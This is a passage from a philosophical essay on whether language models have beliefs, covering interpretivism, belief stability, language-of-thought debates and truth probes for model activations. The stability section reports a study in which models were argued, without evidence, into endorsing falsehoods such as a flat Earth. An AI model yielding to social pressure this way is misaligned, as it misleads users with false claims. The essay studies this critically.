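Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could choose from a million messages at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns would require (10⁶)²⁰, or 10¹²⁰, stored paths, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a theory of what belief is has to cover imaginary cases too, so the objection still stands. Schwitzgebel gives a similar case, an object made of solid balsa wood that always acts just like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Purely behavioural theories imply that the wood believes they are hideous.

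A committed interpretivist can accept the result and say that our intuitions aren't reliable about machines larger than the universe. Schwitzgebel's full account can avoid the result more easily, by treating the look-up machine as an in-between case on the grounds that it has no experiences. But the machine would still have belief*, so this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to leave consciousness out of their account of belief.

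Another reply is to require that the behaviour come from something more compact than a list. Language models would probably meet this requirement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. This is a good reason not to treat language models as look-up machines. But the reply gives up the claim that only behaviour matters, because it distinguishes between systems by how they produce the same behaviour. The requirement is still weak, since both an internal map and a set of internal sentences could meet it.

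### Conduct without a body

Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action, robots might have beliefs but a model that only reads and writes text never could. Suppose a nursing robot puts some pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer, and a large part of our reason is that it went there.

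One reply is that a paralysed woman keeps her beliefs even though she can't act on them. In Schwitzgebel's account of such cases, she has an excuse for the missing behaviour and still has the experiences that go with the belief. A text-only model also has an excuse, but we don't know whether it has the experiences, so the comparison only partly supports the view that it has beliefs.

Looking at what people do with a particular belief is more helpful. People use the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia mostly when talking, writing and planning, and a model can do all of these. Many models also do more than chat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters that Park and colleagues created with a language model in 2023. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the characters' goals influenced which new observations they attended to. Not having a body is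 a more serious problem for beliefs that people show mainly with their bodies, such as the belief that the sea is cold today.

### Several interpretations of the same behaviour

Even bodily action can be hard to interpret. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko uses an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may plunge in because she likes cold water. Posłajko infers that believing something commits a person to very little beyond saying so or nodding when appropriate.

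Interpretivism faces a problem here because an interpreter can fit almost any belief to an action by choosing suitable desires. A model that tells a traveller that the capital of Australia is Sydney may believe it and want to help, may know it is false and want to mislead, or may have no view about Australia. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if a person gave a model's answers, we would assume that the person wanted to be cooperative, and asks whether we should assume the same about the model. Perhaps a model that answers "Canberra" only wants to write the reply people expect, and believes that they expect "Canberra".

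Interpretivists reply that an interpretation has to do more than fit one action. Chalmers's *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* describes the right mental states as the ones that make the best sense of the subject's actions, given constraints and principles of rationality. The same beliefs and desires also have to account for what the model would do in situations that never arise. For example, a model that only wanted to give the expected reply should repeat a popular misconception whenever its reader expects it. Stating in a test what the model stands to gain or lose also makes it harder to explain its behaviour by attributing strange desires to it.

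Two interpretations of a model might still fit everything it would ever do. Davidson saw no problem with this, and compared it to measuring temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a tie would be hard to accept if one interpretation made the model honest and the other made it a liar. But those two would normally predict different behaviour in some possible situation, such as one where the model could lie without any risk of exposure. In that case there is a fact about which interpretation is right, even if nobody has the evidence to find out.

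Interpretivists also need to say which standards make one interpretation better than another. Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, so interpretivists must either stop treating these standards as part of what belief is or let them vary with context. If they vary, a model could count as believing that Canberra is Australia's capital by the standards of a quiz but not those of a travel agency. This fits how people talk about a forgetful friend, but it means that the question "Does the model believe it?" may have no single answer.

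### Belief, imagining and truth

Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if models had internal states that represent the world. They argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Someone who imagines she is the head chef at a French restaurant has done nothing wrong if she isn't, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

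A model with only pretraining seems to have a different standard. Its task is to predict text, so its internal states are good or bad depending on whether they help with that. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same standard to a model that builds an internal picture of the world. A false but simpler picture would meet the standard if it predicted the text better. They conclude that pretrained models do not generally have beliefs.

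When people reward truthful answers in further training, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's states, and Hofweber and colleagues think that these states can then be beliefs. A camera could have the same effect by making the states respond to what is in front of it. So could pretraining on text that developers chose because it was true, but not on text that merely happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit a difficulty with human feedback, which rewards what raters believe to be true, not necessarily what is true. The same worry arises about people, whose senses show them how things appear.

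A superficialist can't accept this argument as it stands, because it makes belief depend on what a system's states are for, which in these examples depends on the system's training. Schwitzgebel says that causal history doesn't matter. But superficialists can still use behaviour to distinguish believing from imagining. A model that believes Sydney is the capital should give up the claim when someone shows it the constitution, while a model writing a story in which Sydney is the capital can read the same document and continue the story, and many chatbots can do both.

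The two accounts disagree about a pretrained model whose prompt makes it behave exactly like a chatbot. Hofweber and colleagues would probably say that the model is only imitating a believer very well. A superficialist who does not require consciousness for belief would say that it has the same beliefs as the chatbot for as long as it behaves that way. The superficialist account is more useful for prediction. Hofweber and colleagues' account better explains why a false statement counts as an error by the chatbot but may be a good continuation by the pretrained model.

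### How much stability is enough

All these views require behaviour to be stable, but none gives a threshold. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Unstable goals would also make it harder for an interpretivist to attribute beliefs to a model, because beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination.

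In early 2025, Schwitzgebel found clear failures of stability in models that now have successors. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first said iron and then, in the same answer, cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought models of the time were already stable enough for belief* about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

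Cappelen and Dever warn against drawing large conclusions from such failures. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because they can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a few absurd mistakes show that a model believes nothing, but it doesn't show that the model has any particular belief. For example, someone who says "waffles" half the time and "eggs" the other half probably has no settled opinion about waffles, even though they have a mind.

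In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk 16 models out of five truths of the kind that should be most stable: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that the capital of Spain is Madrid and not Barcelona. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026. The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and cannot check it, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They offered no evidence against the propositions. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement.

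All 16 models gave in on at least one path. The earlier models typically gave in within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. Some of the later ones rejected such appeals but gave in after conceding that they could not validate their own reasoning. In supplementary material for an earlier version of the study, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five domains, so how firm a model seems depends on how long and how cleverly the researchers push it.

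The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as failing if it failed at least once, so the study does not show how often models give in. It also did not compare the models with people, or these propositions with less central facts. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models did not protect these propositions as core beliefs, the ones on which many others depend. A proposition can be believed without being a core belief. Most people readily give up the belief that a friend lives in Germany when they hear that she has moved, which does not mean they never believed it.

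Giving in without new evidence is more troubling, since belief* is supposed to stay stable when there is none. But it is unclear how much the models' beliefs changed. Some prompts told the model to adopt the user's position and state it plainly with no caveats, so it may just have complied. After one emotional appeal, DeepSeek Reasoner wrote that it was putting down its shield, that there was "Just you and me", and that the Earth is flat. This could be a new persona as easily as a new belief about the Earth. Suspended judgement is ambiguous too, since a student who has just read Descartes may say that she can't be sure she has hands but still act as though she does.

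A follow-up task would help to tell these cases apart. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, someone could ask it to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney, without mentioning the Earth's shape. If its route goes far south over the Pacific, towards Antarctica, the model is still relying on a round Earth, and its earlier statement was closer to politeness than to belief. In the study, GPT-4o carried the flat-Earth claim into other descriptions to some extent, describing horizons as boundaries and the Sun as a lamp circling overhead. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, it could have written the same thing while only supposing that the Earth was flat.

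Schwitzgebel advises asking whether an attribution of belief* is good enough for the purpose at hand. A traveller who asks a chatbot one plain question about Spain needs much less stability from it than a school whose pupils will spend hours trying to argue the chatbot out of its answers.

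## Whether belief needs a particular inner medium

Philosophers who think that behaviour is not enough for belief disagree about what else is needed. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Belief needs an internal representation, meaning a state that stands for something's being the case.
- Belief needs an internal representation with the structure of a sentence.
- Belief needs a public language, such as English, that the believer shares with others.

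If belief needs mental sentences, it also needs representations, because a mental sentence is a kind of representation. No other claim on the list follows from another. A rat could represent its surroundings with an internal map rather than mental sentences, and a chimpanzee could have mental sentences but be unable to speak. Belief could depend on talking to others even if nothing in the speakers' heads resembles a sentence.

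### From representations to mental sentences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske held that an organism represents a condition if part of it has the function of being in a certain state only when that condition holds, and is in that state. For example, certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them down towards the sediment, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. By Dretske's standard, the magnets represent the direction of safe water. He did not credit the bacteria with beliefs, which he thought require many such systems working together and some learning. But nothing in his account requires representations to be sentences. An animal could have one state for "there is a hawk" and another for "there is a hawk and a snake", with no part in common.

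Such an animal would need an entirely new state for every new thought. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The meaning of each sentence depends on its words and how they are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out Fodor's account of belief, which is roughly this:

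X believes that p if and only if X has a mental representation that means that p and plays the role of a belief in X's thinking.

Part of that role is to be used in inferences. For example, a thinker can combine the mental sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to produce "Moby Dick is a mammal".

One of Fodor's arguments is that thought is productive. Someone who can think that Mary gave a test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without obvious limit. Since nobody has infinitely many concepts, people must build new thoughts by combining old parts. Another argument is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. With 1,000 names and 100 relations such as loving, a thinker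 could form nearly 100 million thoughts of this kind (100 × 1,000 × 999).

Critics of the productivity argument reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so there may be no unlimited ability that needs explaining. The systematicity argument avoids this objection. But both arguments show at most that thoughts have reusable parts, and things other than sentences have reusable parts too.

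### How people acquire, store and change beliefs

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum rely more on experiments. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. They leave it to psychologists to discover what that relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs.

Mandelbaum thinks that people acquire beliefs automatically, before assessing them. Schwitzgebel (2022) explains in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that this implies a person who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the representation stays in her mind and influences her thinking. She also believes that they are not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can allow both beliefs because they accept fragmentation, which they explain by separate stores of beliefs in the mind.

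Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take their main evidence about how beliefs change from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend time turning knobs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants the task was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that the people paid $1 had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good. They relieved the discomfort by coming to believe the task had been fun, which would mean they had not lied.

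This is good evidence of lasting internal states that can conflict, but those states need not have the structure of sentences. Two other findings that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite are more relevant to structure. People sort cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The cards are the same, so the difference seems to come from the extra "not" in how people represent the task. In the other experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, people responded faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not speed up responses to a 3. We might expect a simple association between the numbers to work in both directions.

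In both experiments, however, participants had just read an English sentence containing the logical word in question. They may have been relying on their memory of that sentence. If so, the results do not show that their other beliefs have the same structure.

Tests on infants and animals avoid this problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one in which a reward is in one of two cups and the experimenter shows that one of them is empty. An animal that goes to the other cup may have reasoned "A or B, not A, so B", or may just be avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. If one cup is empty, its partner must hold a reward, while the cups in the other pair remain uncertain. Choosing the partner requires more than avoiding the empty cup, but researchers still disagree about whether it requires thinking with "or" and "not" or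 only imagining where the rewards are.

### Maps, images and smells

Maps also have reusable parts. A system of maps that can show a river north of a mountain can normally show the mountain north of the river, and the number of arrangements it can show has no fixed limit. Productivity and systematicity therefore do not favour sentences over maps.

The two differ in what happens when a belief changes. Suppose a traveller thinks Barton is 60 km east of Milton, Corley is 80 km north of Milton, and Ashby is halfway between Barton and Corley. She then learns that Milton is 40 km further north than she thought. On a map, she has to move only one dot.

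| Distance from Milton | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| To Ashby | 50 km | 30 km |
| To Barton | 60 km | 72 km |
| To Corley | 80 km | 40 km |

If she had a list of sentences giving the distances, she would have to edit it line by line. If she corrected only the distance to Ashby, the list would be inconsistent, because no place is 30 km from Ashby, 60 km from Barton and 80 km from Corley. With 100 towns, moving one would change 99 distances.

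People often seem to update many beliefs at once without effort, which fits the map better, but they also often fail to notice what a new fact implies, which fits the list better. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a list could give each town's coordinates and leave the distances to be calculated, so that moving Milton would change only one line. Some philosophers doubt that maps and sentences differ in any important way.

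Logic is harder to represent on a map. The sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open the number and shape of the lakes, which a map cannot easily do. It is also unclear how a map could show that if one singer cancels, either another will perform or there will be no concert. These examples suggest that some beliefs, though not necessarily all, have sentence-like structure. A mind could also mix formats. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions thoughts that join whole maps with a logical word, such as "[map 1] or [map 2]". Fodor also allowed for mental images alongside Mentalese.

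Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend a form of representationalism in which beliefs can take many formats. They point out that even a good verbal description of a friend's face would fit many people you would never mistake for her, so your knowledge of how she looks must be at least partly like an image. People also have beliefs about what coffee smells like and how their native language sounds. Their beliefs about the language let them recognise a foreign accent, so beliefs that are hard to put into words can still support inferences. A critic could object that recognising a smell is an ability, not a belief. This objection is harder to make against the map example, because the traveller can be wrong about where Milton is and can use its position to plan a journey.

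Moore and Botterill also argue that beliefs cannot consist of dispositions, because the same belief can lead to opposite actions. For example, swimmers who all think the sea is cold may act in opposite ways. They compare defining a belief by the actions it leads to with defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each means of transport. This is a good objection to the view that each belief has its own typical pattern of behaviour, but it is less effective against interpretivists, who already attribute beliefs and desires together.

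### Davidson's argument from language

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature without language cannot have beliefs. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To believe something, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must have the concept of a belief, which can be true or false.
3. It can acquire this concept only by interpreting what others say.
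4. So only a creature that can interpret others' speech has beliefs.

The third step relies on Davidson's account of how people understand each other. Suppose someone standing under a garden sprinkler says "It's raining." To understand her, a listener has to separate what she takes to be true from what is true. Davidson thought that only this kind of interpretation gives a creature the idea of truth independent of what anyone believes.

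Davidson later supported the first step with an example about surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised. Davidson thought that this surprise involves the man realising that what he had believed was false.

The usual reply is that a creature can make and correct mistakes without thinking about them as mistakes. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. If the dog then notices the cat in the maple and runs there, it has corrected its view of where the cat is, without needing to think that its earlier belief was false. Small children pose a similar problem for Davidson. Developmental psychologists disagree about when children first understand that people can have false beliefs, but if Davidson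 is right, a child who does not yet understand this believes nothing, not even that her toy is under the blanket.

Davidson replied that we cannot say exactly what the dog believes. It may believe that the cat went up the oak, or that the cat went up the tallest tree in the garden, and the dog's behaviour seems to fit both. But the dog's belief might have the format of a map, and then we would have no reason to expect any English sentence to match it exactly. Researchers now broadly agree that mammals navigate with map-like representations. Mammals could even have mental sentences, since a language of thought could exist in chimpanzees, which cannot speak, as Rey (1998) points out in *Language of thought*.

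These replies leave little support for the first step of Davidson's argument. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that believers must be able to communicate, not that they have sentences in their heads. The table compares what four of the positions require for belief.

| Position | An internal representation | Sentence-like structure | A public language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | Yes, in the central cases | No |
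| Moore and Botterill | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson | No | No | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel | No | No | No |

### Tacit belief

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues mainly against a strong form of representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge normally has a representation with exactly that content. The representation is either present or absent, and it combines with specific desires to cause her actions. Schwitzgebel raises three problems for this view, concerning beliefs that nobody seems to store, beliefs that come and go gradually, and the question of which representations cause a given action.

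Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, illustrates the problem of storage with Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and so on without end. Even without these numerical beliefs, she could describe the beer in many ways, by its brand, price, location and other features. Nine features with ten options each would give a billion (10⁹) closely related beliefs. If Cynthia stored only 1 per cent of them, she would still have 10 million representations of the beer.

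Representationalists usually reply that a person stores only a few core beliefs, such as that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. The others are tacit, meaning the person can quickly derive them when needed. Fodor gave a similar answer about the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which he said needs no representation of its own until it plays a part in someone's reasoning or decisions.

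Schwitzgebel objects that this view counts too much as tacit belief. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but until they do the sum, most people are only disposed to believe it and don't yet believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that a person with conflicting representations might tacitly believe everything, as Pierre would on the coarse-grained view of content. This second objection is weaker, because appealing to fragmentation can avoid that result here too.

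To tell core beliefs from tacit ones, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring how long people take to answer. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate the time taken by the inference from the time taken to understand the words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that speed alone cannot show whether a belief is stored, since people can be slow to recall even a stored password. Response times can still be evidence about which beliefs are core, but only if the questions are equally difficult in other ways.

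A representationalist could also say that only the stored states are beliefs in the scientific sense, and that the everyday use of the word is looser. Fodor was not trying to reproduce everyday categories. This answer avoids the billion representations, but it implies that, strictly speaking, Cynthia does not believe most of what we would ordinarily say she believes about her beer.

### Gradual change and causes of action

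At college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he could no longer recall it but could still pick it out from a list, and eventually he forgot it completely. The belief seems to have faded over many years, whereas a representation is normally either there or not. Schwitzgebel expects children to acquire many beliefs gradually too. If so, equally good tests could give quite different ages for when children acquire a belief.

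Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that storing a representation is different from having access to it. The surname could remain in memory while fewer and fewer prompts bring it back. Moore and Botterill use the same distinction to explain why a man who reads that a bridge is closed, and tells his wife, still drives to it the next morning out of habit. They add that what a person really believes also depends on how widely the representation influences thought and action.

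That is a good account of forgetting, but it brings the two sides closer together. Both now accept that belief can be partial and look at how far the person acts and thinks like a believer. They still disagree about whether there must be a stored representation behind this pattern. Schwitzgebel accepts that there may be one, or even two that contradict each other, but denies that having a representation is the same as having a belief.

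The remaining problem concerns which belief causes an action. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, she may be acting on the belief that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are some cheap bottles in the usual place. In a passage reprinted on downes.ca, Schwitzgebel argues that strong representationalism implies an exact answer about which of these beliefs made her get up. He thinks it would be absurd to examine her brain and announce that it was the belief about Lucky Lager and not the one about beer.

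A representationalist could answer that Cynthia has a single map of the kitchen and that all these sentences partially describe it. Schwitzgebel objects that a map contains much that its owner does not believe. A person whose map includes a triangle need not believe that its angles add up to 180 degrees. If Cynthia uses only part of the map, we can still ask which part. The map still explains why many different sentences can describe one cause equally well. But to use this answer, representationalists must give up the idea that each belief has a representation with exactly the same content. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P*, argues that without this idea, it is no longer clear how the belief we attribute to Cynthia causes her to get up. Moore and Botterill would probably accept that consequence more readily than Fodor, since they never required the contents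 of beliefs to match sentences.

### What each claim would require of a network

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but this does not settle what format their representations have. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* distinguishes a representation's medium from its format. The medium determines all the ways a representation can vary, and the format depends on which of those variations the system's operations use. Ink on paper, for example, can vary in shape, position and colour. Someone reading a sentence uses the shapes and order of the letters but ignores the exact distances between them, whereas a map reader uses the distances. Vectors could likewise carry sentences, maps or something else.

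If belief needs only some internal representation, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia must have a state that carries this information and that it uses in many tasks. A separate learned response to each wording of the question would not be enough. The weights stay the same between conversations, so they are the natural place to look for a lasting belief, while the activations are the natural place to look for one the model is currently using.

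A system could also have a belief without any inner representation of it. Daniel Dennett described a chess program's designer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This predicted the rival's moves well, although nothing in the rival represented that rule. Fodor's defenders reply that a system can follow a rule without representing it, and needs a representation only if it consults the rule. The same distinction applies to a language model, which might store a fact about Canberra or merely have weights that make "Canberra" a likely answer.

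For a belief to be map-like, relations between vectors would have to mirror relations between things, and the network would have to use those relations. Mallory points out that transformers, the usual design for language models, can do this because their attention heads compare vectors with each other, so the distances between vectors can affect what the network does next. Without such an operation, an observer might find a map of Australia in the vectors that the network never used. Mallory thinks these models probably represent things in several formats, so searching for a single one may be misguided.

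Sentence-like structure is more demanding. One requirement is that parts stay the same when they change roles, so the representation of Louise must be the same in "Louise drove Abdel" and "Abdel drove Louise". Suppose a network represents Louise as (1, 0) and Abdel as (0, 1). The table shows three simple ways of combining them.

| Method | Louise drove Abdel | Abdel drove Louise |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two vectors | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
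| Put the driver first and the passenger second | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Put the sum first, then driver minus passenger | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

Adding the vectors loses track of who drove. Giving each role its own place keeps this information, and Louise and Abdel remain separate parts of the list. The last method, which stores the sum and the difference, also keeps it, because adding the two and halving the result gives the driver's vector. For "Louise drove Abdel", that is half of (2, 0), or (1, 0). But each number in this list depends on both people, so no part of it stands for Louise alone.

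Whether the last method counts as sentence-like is a small version of a long dispute. Fodor held that whenever a complex mental sentence occurs, its parts must occur too. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged defenders of neural networks to explain systematicity without a language of thought. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes how Paul Smolensky and others responded with networks that were meant to have combinable representations, and processes sensitive to their structure, without being traditional computers. A network could also run a language of thought, as electronic circuits run a program.

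The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six features typical of a language of thought: separable parts, parts that keep their identity, a structure that applies a predicate to a subject, logical words such as "not" and "if", inferences that depend on the form of a thought, and abstract content. These features tend to occur together, but a system may have only some of them. A network could therefore fall somewhere between having a language of thought and lacking one.

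Davidson requires a believer to have language and to understand that beliefs can be wrong, which has little to do with vectors. Language models produce English and respond to what people write in it, but a chatbot that corrects itself does not show that it understands this, since the dog corrects itself too. The experiments on Moore's paradox are a further reason for caution, because the models seemed to have learned the link between assertion and belief largely as a rule about sentences.

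### Whether fluent text is evidence of inner sentences

A route planner can print "Milton is 50 km from Ashby" by measuring the distance on a stored map, even though it stores no sentence stating that distance. It prints English because its programmers wanted people to be able to read the output. A language model also has to produce sentences, whatever the format of its internal states, so fluent text is only weak evidence that those states are sentence-like.

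The evidence is stronger for people, though still indirect. People who can say "Louise called Abdel" can also say "Abdel called Louise", and psychologists take this as a sign that their thoughts are systematic. But developers train language models on enormous numbers of human sentences, so the same pattern in a model's output may come from the training text. If a model correctly used combinations it cannot have memorised, that would be better evidence of reusable parts. Even this would not show whether those parts form sentences or maps, since both allow new combinations.

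Errors can be more informative about the medium. Models with the reversal curse had learned that A is B but could not say that B is A. Beliefs stored as a list of sentences would produce this error if the model drew no inferences from them. A map-like format such as a family tree would not produce it, because the line between a mother and her child can be followed in either direction. But one-way associations between phrases would also produce the error, so it is stronger evidence against a map-like format than for mental sentences.

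In a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2019 post, Mandelbaum wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, seems deeply at odds with a language of thought. This did not worry him, because he did not think deep learning was a model of the human mind. He also mentioned Quilty-Dunn's observation that it is hard to know what such networks end up representing. A network could therefore have developed sentence-like representations without being designed to. If belief requires such representations, a model without them would have no beliefs, however well it wrote.

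## What a model's internal states add to its words

Researchers with a copy of a language model can look for an internal state behind the answer "Canberra" by recording every activation while the model processes a sentence, changing some of them and running the sentence again. Nobody can do this with a person. Researchers can't see directly what the activations mean, so most rely on probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations.

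### How researchers train and use a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe how to train a probe for truth:

1. Collect statements that people can confidently label true or false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record one layer's activations near the end of the statement, when the model has processed nearly all of it.
3. Give the probe these activations and the labels, but not the text, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels.
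4. Test it on statements about a subject that the training left out.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Real models have thousands of activations for each token at each layer, but suppose a model had only two, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1, with b = 0. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produces the activations (1.5, 1), then s is 2 and the probe gives a probability of 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

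Researchers can also use the direction to steer the model. Moving the activations from (1.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1.8) shifts them backwards along the direction and changes s from 2 to −2, so the probe's probability falls to 0.12. The model then continues from the altered activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" with and without the alteration. If shifting the activations for true statements towards "false" systematically makes the model do worse, that is evidence that the model uses the direction.

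Without steering, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares based on his own bad predictions. The probe is trained to be accurate, so it will use any useful information in the activations, whatever the model does with it. For the same reason, a probe's output of 0.88 need not be the model's degree of belief.

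A complex probe might work out the answer itself. To check for this, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that could combine information from many tokens was right 88 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe did no better than chance after training on random labels, which suggests that it was reading out information rather than computing it. A linear probe was right only 32 per cent of the time, so the failure of a simple probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

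### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The table adapts their tests to the Canberra example.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Apply the probe to settled facts that its training left out |
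| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and survives rewording | Compare "Canberra is the capital" with its negation, a paraphrase, and a longer sentence that joins it to another fact with "and" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on chemistry and arithmetic |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | Push the representation of "Canberra is the capital" towards "false" and see whether the model plans worse journeys |

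Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help to explain why models succeed. It also follows Davidson's assumption that a believer is right about most simple things. But people can confidently label only uncontroversial statements as true or false, and other properties coincide with truth among such statements, so a probe might have learned to detect whether a statement is widely believed or easy to verify online, rather than whether it is true.

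Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should sum to 1. Burns and colleagues applied this idea by training probes to give a statement and its negation probabilities that summed to 1 and were not both near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on their own data, the probes learned to detect which sentence contained "not". They gave one sentence of each pair a probability near 1 and the other near 0, so the probabilities were coherent but did not depend on which sentence was true.

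Uniformity is the most debatable condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as pragmatic. Without it, a probe trained on cities couldn't be used to find out what a model believes about job candidates. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single belief-like representation. Uniformity therefore matters more for measuring a model's beliefs than for deciding whether it has any.

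Use is the hardest to test because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. Better information about Canberra would help an honest travel agent send people to the right city, but it would also help a dishonest one mislead them.

### Why early probes failed on "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones on subjects they had not seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, accuracy on scientific facts was 82 per cent for the original statements and 37 per cent for the negated ones, worse than guessing. Even after they added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes classified only 57 per cent of the negated facts correctly. The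 early probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. The general truth direction points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. They approximate the activations for a statement as

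activations = average for the topic + τ × G + τ × p × P

where G and P are the two directions, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The table shows an invented case in which the polarity-sensitive part is twice as strong as the general part.

| Statement | General part | Polarity-sensitive part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
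| Canberra is in Australia (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Canberra is in Brazil (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Canberra is not in Brazil (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
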